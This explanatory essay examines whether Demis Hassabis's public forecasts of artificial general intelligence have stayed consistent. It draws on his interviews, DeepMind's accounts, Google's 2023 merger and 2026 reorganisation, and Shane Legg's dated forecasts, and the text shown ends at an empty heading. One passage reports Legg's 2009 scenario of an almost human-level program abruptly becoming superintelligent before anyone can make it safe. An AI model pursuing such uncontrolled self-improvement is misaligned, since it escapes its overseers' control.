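# Demis Hassabis on artificial general intelligence: how consistent his interviews have been since DeepMind's founding

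## Hassabis, DeepMind and the interviews being compared

Demis Hassabis is a British artificial intelligence researcher who co-founded the London company DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Born in 1976, he learned chess at four and captained England junior teams. At 17 he was co-designer and lead programmer of *Theme Park*, a video game that sold several million copies, and he later ran his own games studio. He then took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London, where his research showed that people with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region that memory depends on, also struggle to imagine new experiences. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Hassabis ran it until August 2026, when he became its chair and the chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion at the board game Go,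 in March 2016. Its AlphaFold2 later predicted the structure of nearly every known protein. For that work, Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, according to the Royal Society's *Sir Demis Hassabis CBE FREng FRS awarded Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2024* (2024), and David Baker received the other half for designing proteins.

Hassabis has spoken publicly about artificial general intelligence (AGI) since at least 2010, and he describes his views as steady. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him for a forecast in *Demis Hassabis* (2024), he replied that the founders had thought of DeepMind as a 20-year project and that he believed it was on track. In April 2026 he told Harry Stebbings, host of the investment podcast 20VC, that DeepMind had "always been very consistent" in how it defined AGI, according to an unofficial transcript on the website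 Versolexis. His earlier interviews can support or contradict these claims.

### The technical terms

Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, so excelling at one task is not enough. In a conversation at Stanford University in June 2026, which McDowell (2026) published with a transcript, he recalled the chess computer Deep Blue playing the world champion Garry Kasparov when Hassabis was a student. Kasparov's brain impressed him more than the machine did, because Kasparov could also speak five languages, take part in politics and drive a car, while Deep Blue could only play chess.

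Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Each is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, that loosely resemble the connections between brain cells. Hassabis told Lex Fridman in *Demis Hassabis* (2022) that language models "predict the next word". During training, the model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If it assigned probability *p* to the word that does come next, its error is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* falls. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Many newer models also learn from images and sound.

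In reinforcement learning, a system acts, its score goes up or down, and over many attempts it learns to favour the actions that raise the score. Hassabis's example at Stanford was Pong, an Atari game from the 1970s with two bats and a ball. DeepMind gave its system, DQN, the 20,000 or so pixels on the screen, with no separate information about the ball's position or speed. A neural network learned from these pixels to estimate how many points each possible move would eventually bring. At first the system jerked the bat about and lost 21–0. After some months it won a point, then several, then whole games.

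DQN combined reinforcement learning with deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. AlphaGo added search, the examination of possible future moves. Hassabis told Patel that a good model of the game reduces the search needed. By his rough figures, a traditional chess program may look at millions of moves before each decision, AlphaGo at tens of thousands of positions, and a human grandmaster at a few hundred moves.

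Scaling means improving AI with more computing power, more data and larger models while leaving the basic method alone. Patel put the strong version of the idea to Hassabis, that applying enough computing power to a wide enough range of data produces intelligence. Hassabis said scaling was less automatic in practice. A tenfold increase was about the most he would want between generations of models, and engineers had to adjust the training recipe each time. They could often predict how far the model's prediction error would fall, but a lower error did not always bring the improvement they wanted in, say, mathematics.

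The balance between these methods has shifted. DeepMind's early results came from reinforcement learning in games, whereas recent interviewers mostly ask about language models. Remarks about "progress" from 2015 and 2025 may therefore refer to quite different systems.

### The documents

The record for the 2010s consists mainly of press interviews and public lectures. The notes to DeepMind's *The Podcast* (2019) list a few of them: a talk on neuroscience and AGI at the 2010 Singularity Summit, a 2017 *Financial Times* piece, interviews with *The Times* and *The Economist*'s podcast, and a 2019 lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Hassabis chose the topics of his lectures, which he gave to audiences interested in technology or science. The newspapers wrote for general readers, and their reporters chose the questions while editors decided how much of what he said to print.

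Copies of this older material can be poor. *The Deep Mind of Dennis Hassabis*, a post on a St. Cloud State University blog in Minnesota, reproduces part of a question-and-answer interview from January 2015. It gets Hassabis's first name wrong and starts in the middle of an answer. In the only complete exchange, he says reinforcement learning is as important as deep learning. The post is useful evidence of what he thought then, but it doesn't show what else he said that day.

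DeepMind made the 2019 podcast itself. The presenter, the mathematician Hannah Fry, interviewed Hassabis for what the company called a "special extended episode", aimed at the general public. DeepMind's page for the episode has no transcript. Fry interviewed him again for the series in late 2025, and Versolexis has an unofficial transcript. In that interview, she tells him that he has "made pretty good" on his promise to use AI on scientific problems that open the way to many others. A presenter on a company's own programme is not well placed to challenge its chief executive about a failed forecast.

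Fridman, an American podcaster with a large audience, spoke to Hassabis for more than two hours in July 2022 (episode 299) and again in July 2025 (episode 475). He called both interviews an honour, and his questions mostly invite Hassabis to expand on an idea. Both interviews have full transcripts. Fridman published the later one, *Transcript for Demis Hassabis* (2025), on his own site. It names the speakers and comes with a warning about possible errors.

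The 2022 transcript, on the website of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, needs more care. It gives the show's name as the "Lux Readman podcast" and does not mark who is speaking, so a reader could easily attribute Fridman's words to Hassabis. For example, the line "prediction seems to be fundamental to intelligence" is almost certainly Fridman's, because the reply begins with "Yeah" and goes on to describe a DeepMind system as "our most general agent".

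Patel's interview of February 2024 is shorter, at just over an hour, and more technical. Many of his listeners work on AI, and he asks for specifics: a date for AGI, the observation that would make Hassabis stop training a model, and the plan for protecting its weights from theft. He also tells Hassabis that Legg's forecast centred on 2028. The transcript covers the whole conversation, but an editor tidied it for reading, so small differences in phrasing between this interview and another may come from the editing.

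Hassabis gave many interviews in 2026, several of them in a single week. At Davos in January, he appeared with Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival company Anthropic, in a session chaired by the editor of *The Economist*. The World Economic Forum published a transcript made by speech-recognition software. He also recorded a live podcast with the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz (2026), who released the full conversation to paying subscribers. The trade site CMSWire also published the text, as *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*. Another Davos interview, Sources' *Demis Hassabis on what's next for Google DeepMind*, took place before a live audience.

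In February, Fortune (2026) ran short quotations from a longer filmed interview and directed readers to the transcript. Stebbings's interview followed on 7 April, and the show's page, 20VC's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution* (2026), lists the topics. In June, Stanford's president, Jonathan Levin, and students asked the questions at the university. Software produced the Stanford transcript too, and an editor lightly corrected it.

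One of the year's interviews with Hassabis appeared in *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. It is less independent than it looks, because the interviewer, James Manyika, is a senior vice-president at Google.

### What "consistent" can mean

A speaker who returns to one subject for sixteen years can be consistent in at least five ways:

- the same words: he uses the same phrase, such as "within the next decade", in different years;
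- the same implied date: the year in which he speaks, plus the number of years he gives, comes to the same total each time;
- the same definition: "AGI" covers the same abilities in each statement;
- the same conditions: he attaches the same "ifs", for example that researchers must first invent something new;
- conduct that matches the words: he and his company do what someone who believed the statement would do.

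The wording of a forecast can change while the date it implies stays the same. For example, an engineer building a railway tunnel might say in 2012 that passengers will travel through it in twenty years, if the rock is as soft as the surveys suggest. In 2022 she might say that the tunnel will open in ten years. Both forecasts imply an opening in 2032.

A reporter then asks what "open" means, and she explains that freight will go through first and passengers some years later, which makes her definition easier to meet. She no longer includes the condition about the rock. Her firm has yet to order a drilling machine, which is odd if she believes her own date. If she had repeated "twenty years" in 2022, her wording would have stayed the same but the date would have moved to 2042.

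Inconsistency is not always a fault. A forecaster who learns something important should change the forecast, and one who never changes it should also explain why. Hassabis is open about some of his changes of mind. In 2025 he told Fridman that five or ten years earlier he would have expected a machine to need some way of acting in the world, perhaps through a robot, before it could understand that a glass pushed off a table may shatter and spill. DeepMind's video generator, Veo, had since learned a good deal of this intuitive physics from video footage, which he called "pretty surprising". Here he gives both his old view and the evidence that changed it. When he doesn't explain a change, it is harder to interpret, and commercial interest or the setting of the interview becomes a more likely explanation.

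### Comparing press quotations with transcripts

Newspapers print a few of a speaker's words, while podcasts publish nearly all of them. The headline of Bove's (2023) *Fortune* article, *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*, quotes only four of Hassabis's words. The rest, including the statement that AI with human-level intelligence is what could be a few years away, is the magazine's phrasing. Readers can't tell from the headline alone how firmly he put it or whether he also named a longer period.

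Paraphrase also makes the interviews harder to compare. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026), published in October in the Indian newspaper *Free Press Journal*, summarises a *Wall Street Journal* profile. It quotes Hassabis directly as saying "It's soon" and "I'm updating nearer and nearer", but the figure of two to three years appears only in the reporter's words, at second hand. Kanchwala also notes that other outlets give different figures for the forecasts Hassabis made earlier in the year. There is therefore good evidence that his forecast has moved closer, but weaker evidence of how far.

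Cutting also affects some of the five kinds of consistency more than others. Editors remove conditions and qualifications first to save space, while a two-hour podcast keeps them. Someone comparing press quotations from the 2010s with transcripts from the 2020s could easily conclude that Hassabis had grown more cautious, when only the format had changed. A condition in an early quotation is good evidence that he held it, but the lack of one is very little evidence that he didn't.

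The interviewers also asked different questions. In 2022 Fridman began with the Turing test, which judges a machine by whether it can pass for a human in conversation, and then asked about Hassabis's childhood. Patel asked when AGI would arrive. If Hassabis didn't discuss a topic, it may be only because nobody raised it. The record also includes only interviews he agreed to give. In November 2025 Alphabet declined to make him available to reporters investigating, among other matters, a DeepMind trading project that involved the asset manager BlackRock.

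Hassabis's recollections also need checking. Telling the Pong story at Stanford, he said the stretch without a single point had felt like six months, then added that "maybe it was only two months". The slip is harmless, but his 2024 account of what the founders expected in 2010 also relies on memory, and a lecture or interview from the time is better evidence.

Interviews are safest to compare when the same person conducted them. Fry and Fridman each interviewed Hassabis again after a gap of years. So did Billy Perrigo of *TIME*, who first interviewed him in November 2022, a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT. Perrigo quoted Hassabis's warning from that interview in the introduction to his second, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025).

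## Google's commercial interest in DeepMind, 2014 to 2026

Hassabis gave nearly all of these interviews as the head of a business that Google owned. Google's expectations of DeepMind changed a great deal. For most of its first decade as owner, Google paid for research, and DeepMind had no large consumer product of its own. Since 2023, DeepMind has been responsible for Gemini, which Google has built into many of its services.

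### The 2014 purchase

Google confirmed the deal on 26 January 2014 but declined to give a price. Oreskovic and Roumeliotis (2014), in *Google to buy artificial intelligence company DeepMind*, repeated a figure of $400 million from the technology site Re/code, which had not said where it got the number. The AFP report *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) gave a range of $400 million to $500 million. The Guardian's *Google acquires UK artificial intelligence startup Deepmind for £400m* (2014) gave the price in pounds, equivalent to about $660 million at the time. Later reports are closer to the Guardian's figure, with the business publication CFO giving around $600 million and Reuters around $650 million in 2026. The higher price is therefore more likely, and some of the variation in early reports may come from confusion between pounds and dollars.

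### DeepMind's accounts

DeepMind files yearly accounts with Companies House, the UK's register of companies. It had its first revenue in 2016, according to City AM's *Google's DeepMind tripled its multimillion pound spending on artificial intelligence tech talent*. Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* covers 2017 and 2018, Thomson's *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount* (2020) covers 2019, and TechTalks' *DeepMind becomes profitable* (2021) covers 2020. The later figures come from DeepMind's own filings, each titled *Directors' Report and Financial Statements*. The 2023 filing covers 2021 and 2022, the 2024 filing covers 2023, and the July 2025 filing covers 2024.

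| Year | Turnover (£ million) | Profit or loss (£ million) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 40 | −94 | City AM |
| 2017 | 54 | −302 | Bloomberg |
| 2018 | 103 | −470 | Bloomberg |
| 2019 | 266 | −477 | Thomson |
| 2020 | 826 | +44 | TechTalks |
| 2021 | 1,365 | +102 | DeepMind |
| 2022 | 1,081 | +61 | DeepMind |
| 2023 | 1,527 | +113 | DeepMind |
| 2024 | 1,325 | +174 | DeepMind |

DeepMind lost about £1.34 billion from 2016 to 2019. Most of the money went on staff, whose costs nearly doubled in 2018 to £398 million. DeepMind also owed £1.04 billion due for repayment in 2019. Google waived a loan of £1.1 billion that year, as Thomson reported.

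DeepMind moved into profit in 2020 entirely because its turnover more than tripled, as its expenses rose from £717 million to £780 million. ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* noted that the company gave no specific reason for the jump in turnover and mentioned a suggestion of "creative accounting". Later filings define turnover as payments for research and development from other companies in the Google group. DeepMind's profit therefore depends on what Google chooses to pay it, and the accounts can't show whether the research earned Google anything from outside customers.

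The filings also show that DeepMind kept few features of an ordinary company. Other Alphabet companies employ its staff. Hassabis was not one of its legal directors at any time from 2022 to 2024. In 2023 DeepMind paid a dividend of £175 million, more than its profit for the year. Its directors rely on Google's written assurance that it will keep funding the company for at least twelve months.

Hassabis had a financial reason to make DeepMind sound promising in interviews well before Gemini existed. In the 2010s he most needed to persuade whoever approved DeepMind's budget at Google.

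### ChatGPT and the 2023 merger

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google feared for its search business and declared a "code red", according to Nolan (2026) in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. On 20 April 2023 Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, announced that DeepMind would merge with Google Brain, a separate AI research group that Jeff Dean had co-founded in California in 2011. The Verge's *Google's big AI push will combine Brain and DeepMind into one team* reported that Hassabis would lead the new unit, Google DeepMind, with Dean as chief scientist. Pichai said he was combining the groups to "significantly accelerate our progress" in AI.

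Hassabis has described the merger in similar terms, and nobody involved seems to deny that competition prompted it. 1001rss' *Google DeepMind started moving faster by acting like a startup* reports that he said in the 20VC interview of April 2026 that Google had pooled its researchers and scarce computing power to catch up with rivals. "A lot of it was assembling together all the ingredients we already had," he said.

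According to *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is steering Google's AI*, Briefly's summary of a press profile, Hassabis had spent years trying to win DeepMind more independence and now had a team of more than 6,000 inside Google's main AI operation. In this new role, whenever he discussed the limits of language models, he was also commenting on his employer's product.

### Gemini's commercial scale

Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* reported more than 750 million monthly users for the Gemini app and 8 million paid seats for the business version, four months after that version launched. Alphabet expected capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026. At that rate, it would spend an amount equal to DeepMind's likely purchase price in less than two days. In *Q4 earnings call*, Pichai called the launch of Gemini 3 in late 2025 "a major milestone" and said annual revenue had passed $400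 billion for the first time.

Revenue at Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI services to businesses, was 82% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). In the third quarter it was 103% higher, at $30.7 billion, and the Gemini app reached 1 billion users (Huamani, 2026, *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*). Cloud customers also pay for chips and storage, so Cloud revenue overstates what Gemini itself brings in.

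Google depends less than its main rivals on having the best model. Search and related advertising still brought in $63.3 billion in the third quarter, about twice as much as Cloud. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the testing company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that winning on models was "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google could do well without leading. Despite Cloud's record growth, Alphabet's shares fell more than 10% in after-hours trading on 28 October because total revenue and profit were below analysts' forecasts.

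### The reorganisation of August 2026

At the start of 2026, many in the industry thought Gemini 3 had closed Google's gap with OpenAI and Anthropic. In May, Google presented its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, and promised to release it in June, but it missed that date and then another in mid-July. In one week in June, Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Gemini, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, said he would join Anthropic.

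On 5 August Pichai and Hassabis each wrote to staff, and Google published both messages. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* announced that Hassabis would become chair and chief scientist and would continue to lead Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company that grew out of DeepMind. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the unit's chief technology officer and a DeepMind researcher for 13 years, took over Gemini, frontier research and the app. His title is senior vice-president rather than chief executive, and he reports to Pichai.

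Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, all well-known researchers, left the same day to start a company called Discovery Loop. Google has invested in the company and supplies its computing power. Dean told *The New York Times* that the company might make decisions that were not in its own financial interests. Axios, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, interpreted this to mean that Dean would have more freedom outside a public company.

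Alphabet's shares fell 4% on the news, according to Cai's Reuters report, *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role*, and ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, put the fall at around 5%.

Hassabis said he would hand over daily operations to make time for "the big picture", because AGI was approaching. He had worked towards it all his life, he wrote, and "like many of you, I feel it is close at hand". Pichai wrote that the two had long been discussing such a role and that Hassabis was already spending much of his time on outside engagements. An Alphabet spokesperson told Cai that Hassabis would study the effects of AGI on society and have few people reporting to him.

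Reporters put more weight on Google's market position. Cai noted that Alphabet had not explained what prompted the moves or why they happened at the same time. A source told him that senior leaders at Google Cloud welcomed Kavukcuoglu and expected him to focus Gemini more on products. A year earlier, some people who had worked with Hassabis told Reuters that he often put science ahead of making money for Google. His allies inside the company denied this.

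Nolan interviewed three current DeepMind engineers and one former employee. The engineers said the model was late because coding had not been given enough priority, and one said Google had been preoccupied with protecting search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. The staff described burnout and a shift of power from London to California, and said they rarely saw Hassabis. Google accepted that it needed to improve at coding but disputed most of the rest. Its spokesperson said that Hassabis was often in the London office and that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. Company sources also told Axios that low morale had contributed to the delay.

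Both accounts could be partly true. One engineer told Nolan that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time, which is consistent with either a slow demotion or a handover that he and Pichai had planned together. Nolan's sources are few and anonymous, and some were upset about the change. But the company's version doesn't explain why nobody inherited the title of chief executive, or why Hassabis stepped back while the flagship model was late. The approach of AGI could equally have been a reason for him to stay in charge of building it.

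"Close at hand" also gives no number of years, so it can't be compared with the dates in his earlier forecasts. The memo had practical purposes as well. In it he explained his own move to employees whom competitors were trying to hire, and told them that Google had "all the ingredients to lead from here". None of this shows that he didn't believe what he wrote about AGI.

Google's position had improved by the end of the year. On 30 November, Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026) reported Kavukcuoglu's view that AI systems were speeding up the development of their successors, and that this was helping Gemini compete more closely with OpenAI and Anthropic.

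### What each explanation of a changed statement predicts

Suppose Hassabis tells one interviewer that AGI is ten years away and later tells another that it is five. If commercial interest explains the change, the new estimate should come around the time of a business event, such as a product launch, a reorganisation or a contest for staff, and it should help Google at that moment. For example, while Google is behind in language models, he might stress the abilities those models lack, then drop the point once Gemini is ahead.

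If evidence changed Hassabis's mind, the change should follow a technical result that he can name. The views of academics, outside forecasters and others with no stake in Google or its rivals should also shift in the same direction at about the same time. The views of OpenAI or Anthropic employees are a weaker check because their incentives are similar to his.

If the interview setting caused the differences instead, Hassabis's answers would vary within the same week, depending on who was asking and how long he had to reply. The differences would mostly disappear when one interviewer asked him the same question twice.

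Commercial and technical explanations for a change in Hassabis's forecasts are hard to separate around the main dates. ChatGPT threatened Google's search business, but it was also strong evidence of what larger language models could do, so a shorter forecast in early 2023 would fit either explanation. The same is true of Gemini 3. Changes that happened well away from a launch, or that went against Google's interest, are the most useful for telling the two explanations apart. For instance, commercial interest would be a poor explanation if Hassabis said that a rival's model had changed his mind.

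Google's commercial interest could favor either a near or a distant date for AGI. A near date attracts investors and researchers and makes spending of $180 billion a year easier to justify, while a distant one reassures regulators and the public, who might otherwise demand controls. A critic can therefore find a commercial motive for any change in Hassabis's forecasts. A fair test of the commercial explanation would specify in advance that he gives shorter forecasts to investors and recruits and longer ones to legislators and the general press. If he gave all of them the same date in the same month, that would count against the explanation.

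## Forecasts in the 2010s: a 20-year plan and "many decades away"

Hassabis says that DeepMind's founders thought of the company as a 20-year project, which would put AGI at about 2030. The most precise surviving forecast from that period, Shane Legg's, also points to the late 2020s. Hassabis's own statements from the 2010s are vaguer. In November 2015 he described human-level AI as "many decades away", which puts it long after 2030.

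### Legg's dated forecasts

Legg met Hassabis in 2009, while a researcher at University College London (UCL). On Halloween that year he gave a talk on machine superintelligence to about 50 people at Birkbeck College. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes the final slide. Legg assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would perform 10¹⁵ calculations per second, researchers would have powerful learning algorithms, and neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would be working on brain-like AGI, and the most promising would get access to supercomputers a thousand times faster than a desktop. An almost human-level program might suddenly become superintelligent on one of these machines. Legg expected that nobody would by then have a practical theory of how to make such a system safe.

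He gave exact years that December in a blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009). He wrote that he had predicted "roughly human level AGI" for 2025 throughout the previous ten years. He still considered 2025 the most likely year, but his mean estimate was 2028 because he thought AGI might take until the 2030s. He was 90% confident that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

Legg began by plotting the speed of the world's fastest computers over 50 years and extending the trend, which gave about 10¹⁸ calculations per second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030. He concluded that a shortage of computing power would probably not prevent AGI, and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. Faster machines would help them search and let them use less efficient algorithms.

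Legg looked to neuroscience for the algorithms. Studies suggested that the brain uses temporal difference learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which the learner keeps updating its prediction of future reward as new information arrives. Computer scientists already knew how to program this. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, was much harder to understand, and Legg didn't expect neuroscience to help much with it for at least five years. He guessed that machine learning would produce a substitute within ten years, perhaps from deep belief networks, an early form of deep learning. His forecast depends heavily on this guess, which he had no trend line to support.

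In the comments, Carl Shulman asked how Legg could be 90% confident in an 18-year window when other experts, such as the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, disagreed. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg replied, adding that he didn't expect cognitive science to contribute much to AGI. Legg said the few people he had asked who followed both neuroscience and AGI had estimates similar to his own, but acknowledged that this was probably a biased sample. Hassabis followed both fields, but Legg didn't name anyone he had asked.

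Other people soon simplified the forecast. Al Fin (2009), in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, put only 2025 in the headline. Al Fin also wrote that Legg predicted computers capable of 10¹⁸ calculations per second would be commonplace by 2020, although Legg's graph showed only the world's fastest computers.

Legg later described his forecast as a log-normal distribution, a curve with a long tail of late dates. For a curve of this shape, the median, the year by which AGI is as likely as not, follows from the other two figures:

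median = mode^(1/3) × mean^(2/3)

Counting from the start of 2010, the mode is 15 years away and the mean 18, so the median is about 17 years away, or 2027. In a 2011 interview mentioned in a 2023 TIME profile, he gave a very similar estimate, a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028.

The middle of Legg's forecast had stayed in the same place, but he had become less sure that AGI would come soon after it. His 2009 range implied at most a 10% chance that AGI would arrive after 2036. In the 2011 interview, he gave 2050 as the year by which AGI was 90% likely, even assuming that no war or disaster interrupted progress.

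Legg told TIME that he had first made the prediction more than two decades earlier, after reading a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and had not changed his mind. In December 2025 he still gave a 50% chance by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, but this forecast was for "minimal AGI", a system that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. He expected full AGI, which is closer to what Hassabis means by the term, three to six years later. "Roughly human level" in 2009 could have meant either, so it is hard to say whether his forecast stayed the same.

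### Hassabis at the Singularity Summit, 2010

On 14 August 2010, Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, a conference about the prospect of machines rapidly becoming far more intelligent than people. Legg gave a talk there on measuring intelligence, according to *Some Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010). The fullest account of Hassabis's talk is in Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* (2019), an article for *The Economist*'s magazine *1843*.

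Hassabis told the audience that researchers had tried two routes to AGI. Some had written rules for a machine to follow, but he thought the brain was too subtle to describe this way. Others were copying the brain's physical networks, which he compared to studying a computer's transistors to find out how Microsoft Excel works. He proposed to work out the brain's general methods and program those instead. For example, recent studies suggested that the brain replays experiences during sleep to extract general principles from them.

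Hodson reports no date from the talk. Hassabis did give one in an interview published two days earlier, The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010), but only for building AGI by copying the brain's physical structure. He said AGI by that method was "at least 50 years away", in 2060 or later. He was explaining why he had rejected the method, which suggests that he expected his own approach to be quicker.

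Hassabis had good reason to sound optimistic at the Summit. According to Hodson, he had spent a year trying to get an invitation because he wanted to meet Peter Thiel, the investor who funded the conference. Thiel had said there the previous year that his greatest fear was that the Singularity would take too long. Thiel later supplied £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised. A forecast of AGI within 20 years would have suited both him and the audience. Hodson doesn't mention Hassabis making one to Thiel in private.

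### Three statements from 2015

In *General Purpose Learning Machines*, a short essay published in January 2015 in a collection about machines that think on the website Edge, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015) welcomed the new enthusiasm for AI but said some people had become too optimistic. They wrote that human-level AI was not "just around the corner" and that solving the many difficult technical problems that remained would take "a generation of talented researchers" with plenty of computing power. They expected this timeline to disappoint the most optimistic observers, but thought it would give researchers time to deal with questions of safety and ethics.

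In this phrase, "generation" can mean a period of 25 to 30 years, which would put human-level AI at 2040 to 2045, or a group of people of similar age, who might finish the work in 15 years or in 40. Most readers would probably have understood it as a long time, especially straight after a warning about over-optimism.

Wired's UK edition reported later that year that DeepMind had a "20-year roadmap". The roadmap would end in 2030 if counted from the company's founding, or in 2035 if counted from the year of the article. The phrase alone doesn't establish that Hassabis expected to have AGI by the end of it, because a roadmap sets out work to do.

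On 4 November, Hassabis gave a public lecture at the British Museum for the Royal Television Society and the Institution of Engineering and Technology. In *Will smart machines out-create us?*, Bell (2015) reported the lecture for the television society. Hassabis acknowledged that AI raised ethical questions and said people should start the debate now, although "human-level, general artificial intelligence is many decades away". When an audience member brought up Stephen Hawking's recent warning that AI could end the human race, Hassabis answered that it was easy to get carried away with science-fiction scenarios that were also "many decades away".

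This is his clearest forecast of the decade. It is a direct quotation, and the words "human-level" and "general" mean that he was talking about AGI rather than a more distant superintelligence. He told the same audience, many of whom worked in television, that better systems for recommending programmes would be available sooner, in "four or five years". But he said most of their jobs were safe for a long time, and that directing films as well as Ridley Scott would be one of the last things a computer learned to do, if it ever did.

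### Interviews from 2016 to 2019

*The Guardian* used almost the same phrase, "many decades off", in 2016. The wording was the reporter's, so it supports the British Museum quotation but is not a second statement by Hassabis.

*Probably the smartest brain in Britain* (Whipple, 2018), a profile in *The Times Magazine*, gives no date for AGI. Whipple wrote that Hassabis thought AI could learn to work like a scientist "in the medium term", forming hypotheses and designing experiments. Hassabis spoke of a breakthrough "at the Nobel prize level of challenge". He also said he would be much more pessimistic about the world if he didn't know that something as "game-changing" as AI was on the way, and mentioned Alzheimer's disease and climate change as problems on which people were making almost no progress. This sounds more hopeful than the 2015 lecture, but "medium term" is Whipple's phrase and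 could mean ten years or thirty.

Hassabis's colleagues disagreed about how long AGI might take, and some doubted that DeepMind would reach it at all by the methods it was using. Current and former researchers at DeepMind and Google told Hodson anonymously that the company relied too much on simulated environments such as games. Most real problems have no score for a program to improve. Hodson added that the program DeepMind had trained to play the Atari game Breakout would fail if someone moved the bat even slightly higher on the screen.

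### The implied dates

The table treats a generation as 25 to 30 years and "many decades" as at least three, although most people would probably mean more.

| Date | Whose words | Wording | Implied date of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | Legg | Mode 2025, mean 2028 | 2025–2028 |
| August 2010 | Hassabis | "At least 50 years", by copying the brain's structure | 2060 or later, by a method he rejected |
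| January 2015 | Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman | "A generation of talented researchers" | About 2040–2045 |
| 2015 | Wired UK | "20-year roadmap" | 2030 if counted from 2010, 2035 from 2015 |
| November 2015 | Hassabis | "Many decades away" | 2045 or later |
| 2016 | *The Guardian*'s reporter | "Many decades off" | 2046 or later |
| December 2018 | Whipple, paraphrasing Hassabis | "Medium term", for AI that works like a scientist | None |

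In November 2015 the year 2030 was just over 14 years away, far short of "many decades". Three plausible explanations would reconcile the lecture with a 20-year project.

### The roadmap as a research plan

A company can plan 20 years of research without expecting to finish in that time. At Stanford in 2026, in the conversation published by McDowell, Hassabis recalled offering investors a two-step plan in 2010: solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. Neither step has a date. At the British Museum, according to Bell, he described DeepMind as an "Apollo programme" with "ambitious, long-term goals". He told Whipple that his career since his teens had been "a pretty coordinated plan", with a company like DeepMind always in mind. These remarks all describe what he wanted to do and in what order.

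If the roadmap was only a plan, it doesn't conflict with the lecture, because Hassabis could have mapped out research to 2030 and still expected AGI well after that. The comparison with Apollo fits this reading less well, because President Kennedy gave that programme a deadline.

However, Hassabis has since treated the 20 years as a prediction. When an interviewer asked in 2025 whether the "20-year mission" was on track, he said it was "pretty much dead on track", according to Wired's *Demis Hassabis on the Future of Work in the Age of AI*. That answer is evidence of an accurate forecast only if the original plan included a date for AGI. The closest match from the time is Legg's mean of 2028, 18 years after the founding. Hassabis may have shared his co-founder's estimate, but his published remarks from 2010 don't include it.

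### Public caution

Hassabis may instead have expected AGI around 2030 and given the public a later date. The strongest evidence for this is Legg's signature on the Edge essay. Legg's average date for AGI was only 13 years after the essay's publication, and a generation of 25 years or more would have put AGI past the end of his 90% range. Since Legg says he never changed his mind, he either signed a statement he thought too pessimistic or took "a generation" to mean a group of people. Either way, many readers would have expected AGI later than Legg did.

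Legg was more open with people who wanted to work at DeepMind. He told TIME that he often talked to job applicants about how soon AGI could arrive, partly to see how they reacted, because many people found the idea "completely bonkers". Lila Ibrahim, the company's chief operating officer, said her conversations with him had made her worry about her children's future. AGI researchers also had professional reasons for discretion. Replying to a comment on his 2009 post, Legg said most of those he knew left the term out of their papers because they feared other academics would think them cranks.

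Hodson wrote that DeepMind also believed it had to proceed carefully to avoid scaring the public with the prospect of AGI. He was discussing its approval process for research papers, and most of his 25 sources were anonymous, so this is only indirect evidence about a lecture. Whipple noticed that Hassabis, like others in the field, had a "rehearsed answer" to questions about an AI catastrophe. At the British Museum, his audience had heard Hawking's warning and was worried about its own jobs, so a distant date was more reassuring than a near one.

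Most of the evidence for a shorter private forecast concerns Legg, though, and Hassabis may have thought Legg was too optimistic. Hassabis also seems to have given no date at the Singularity Summit, where a short forecast would have pleased the audience. He may have disliked making predictions. If he privately expected AGI by about 2030, he told the audience at the British Museum something he didn't believe.

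### A change of mind

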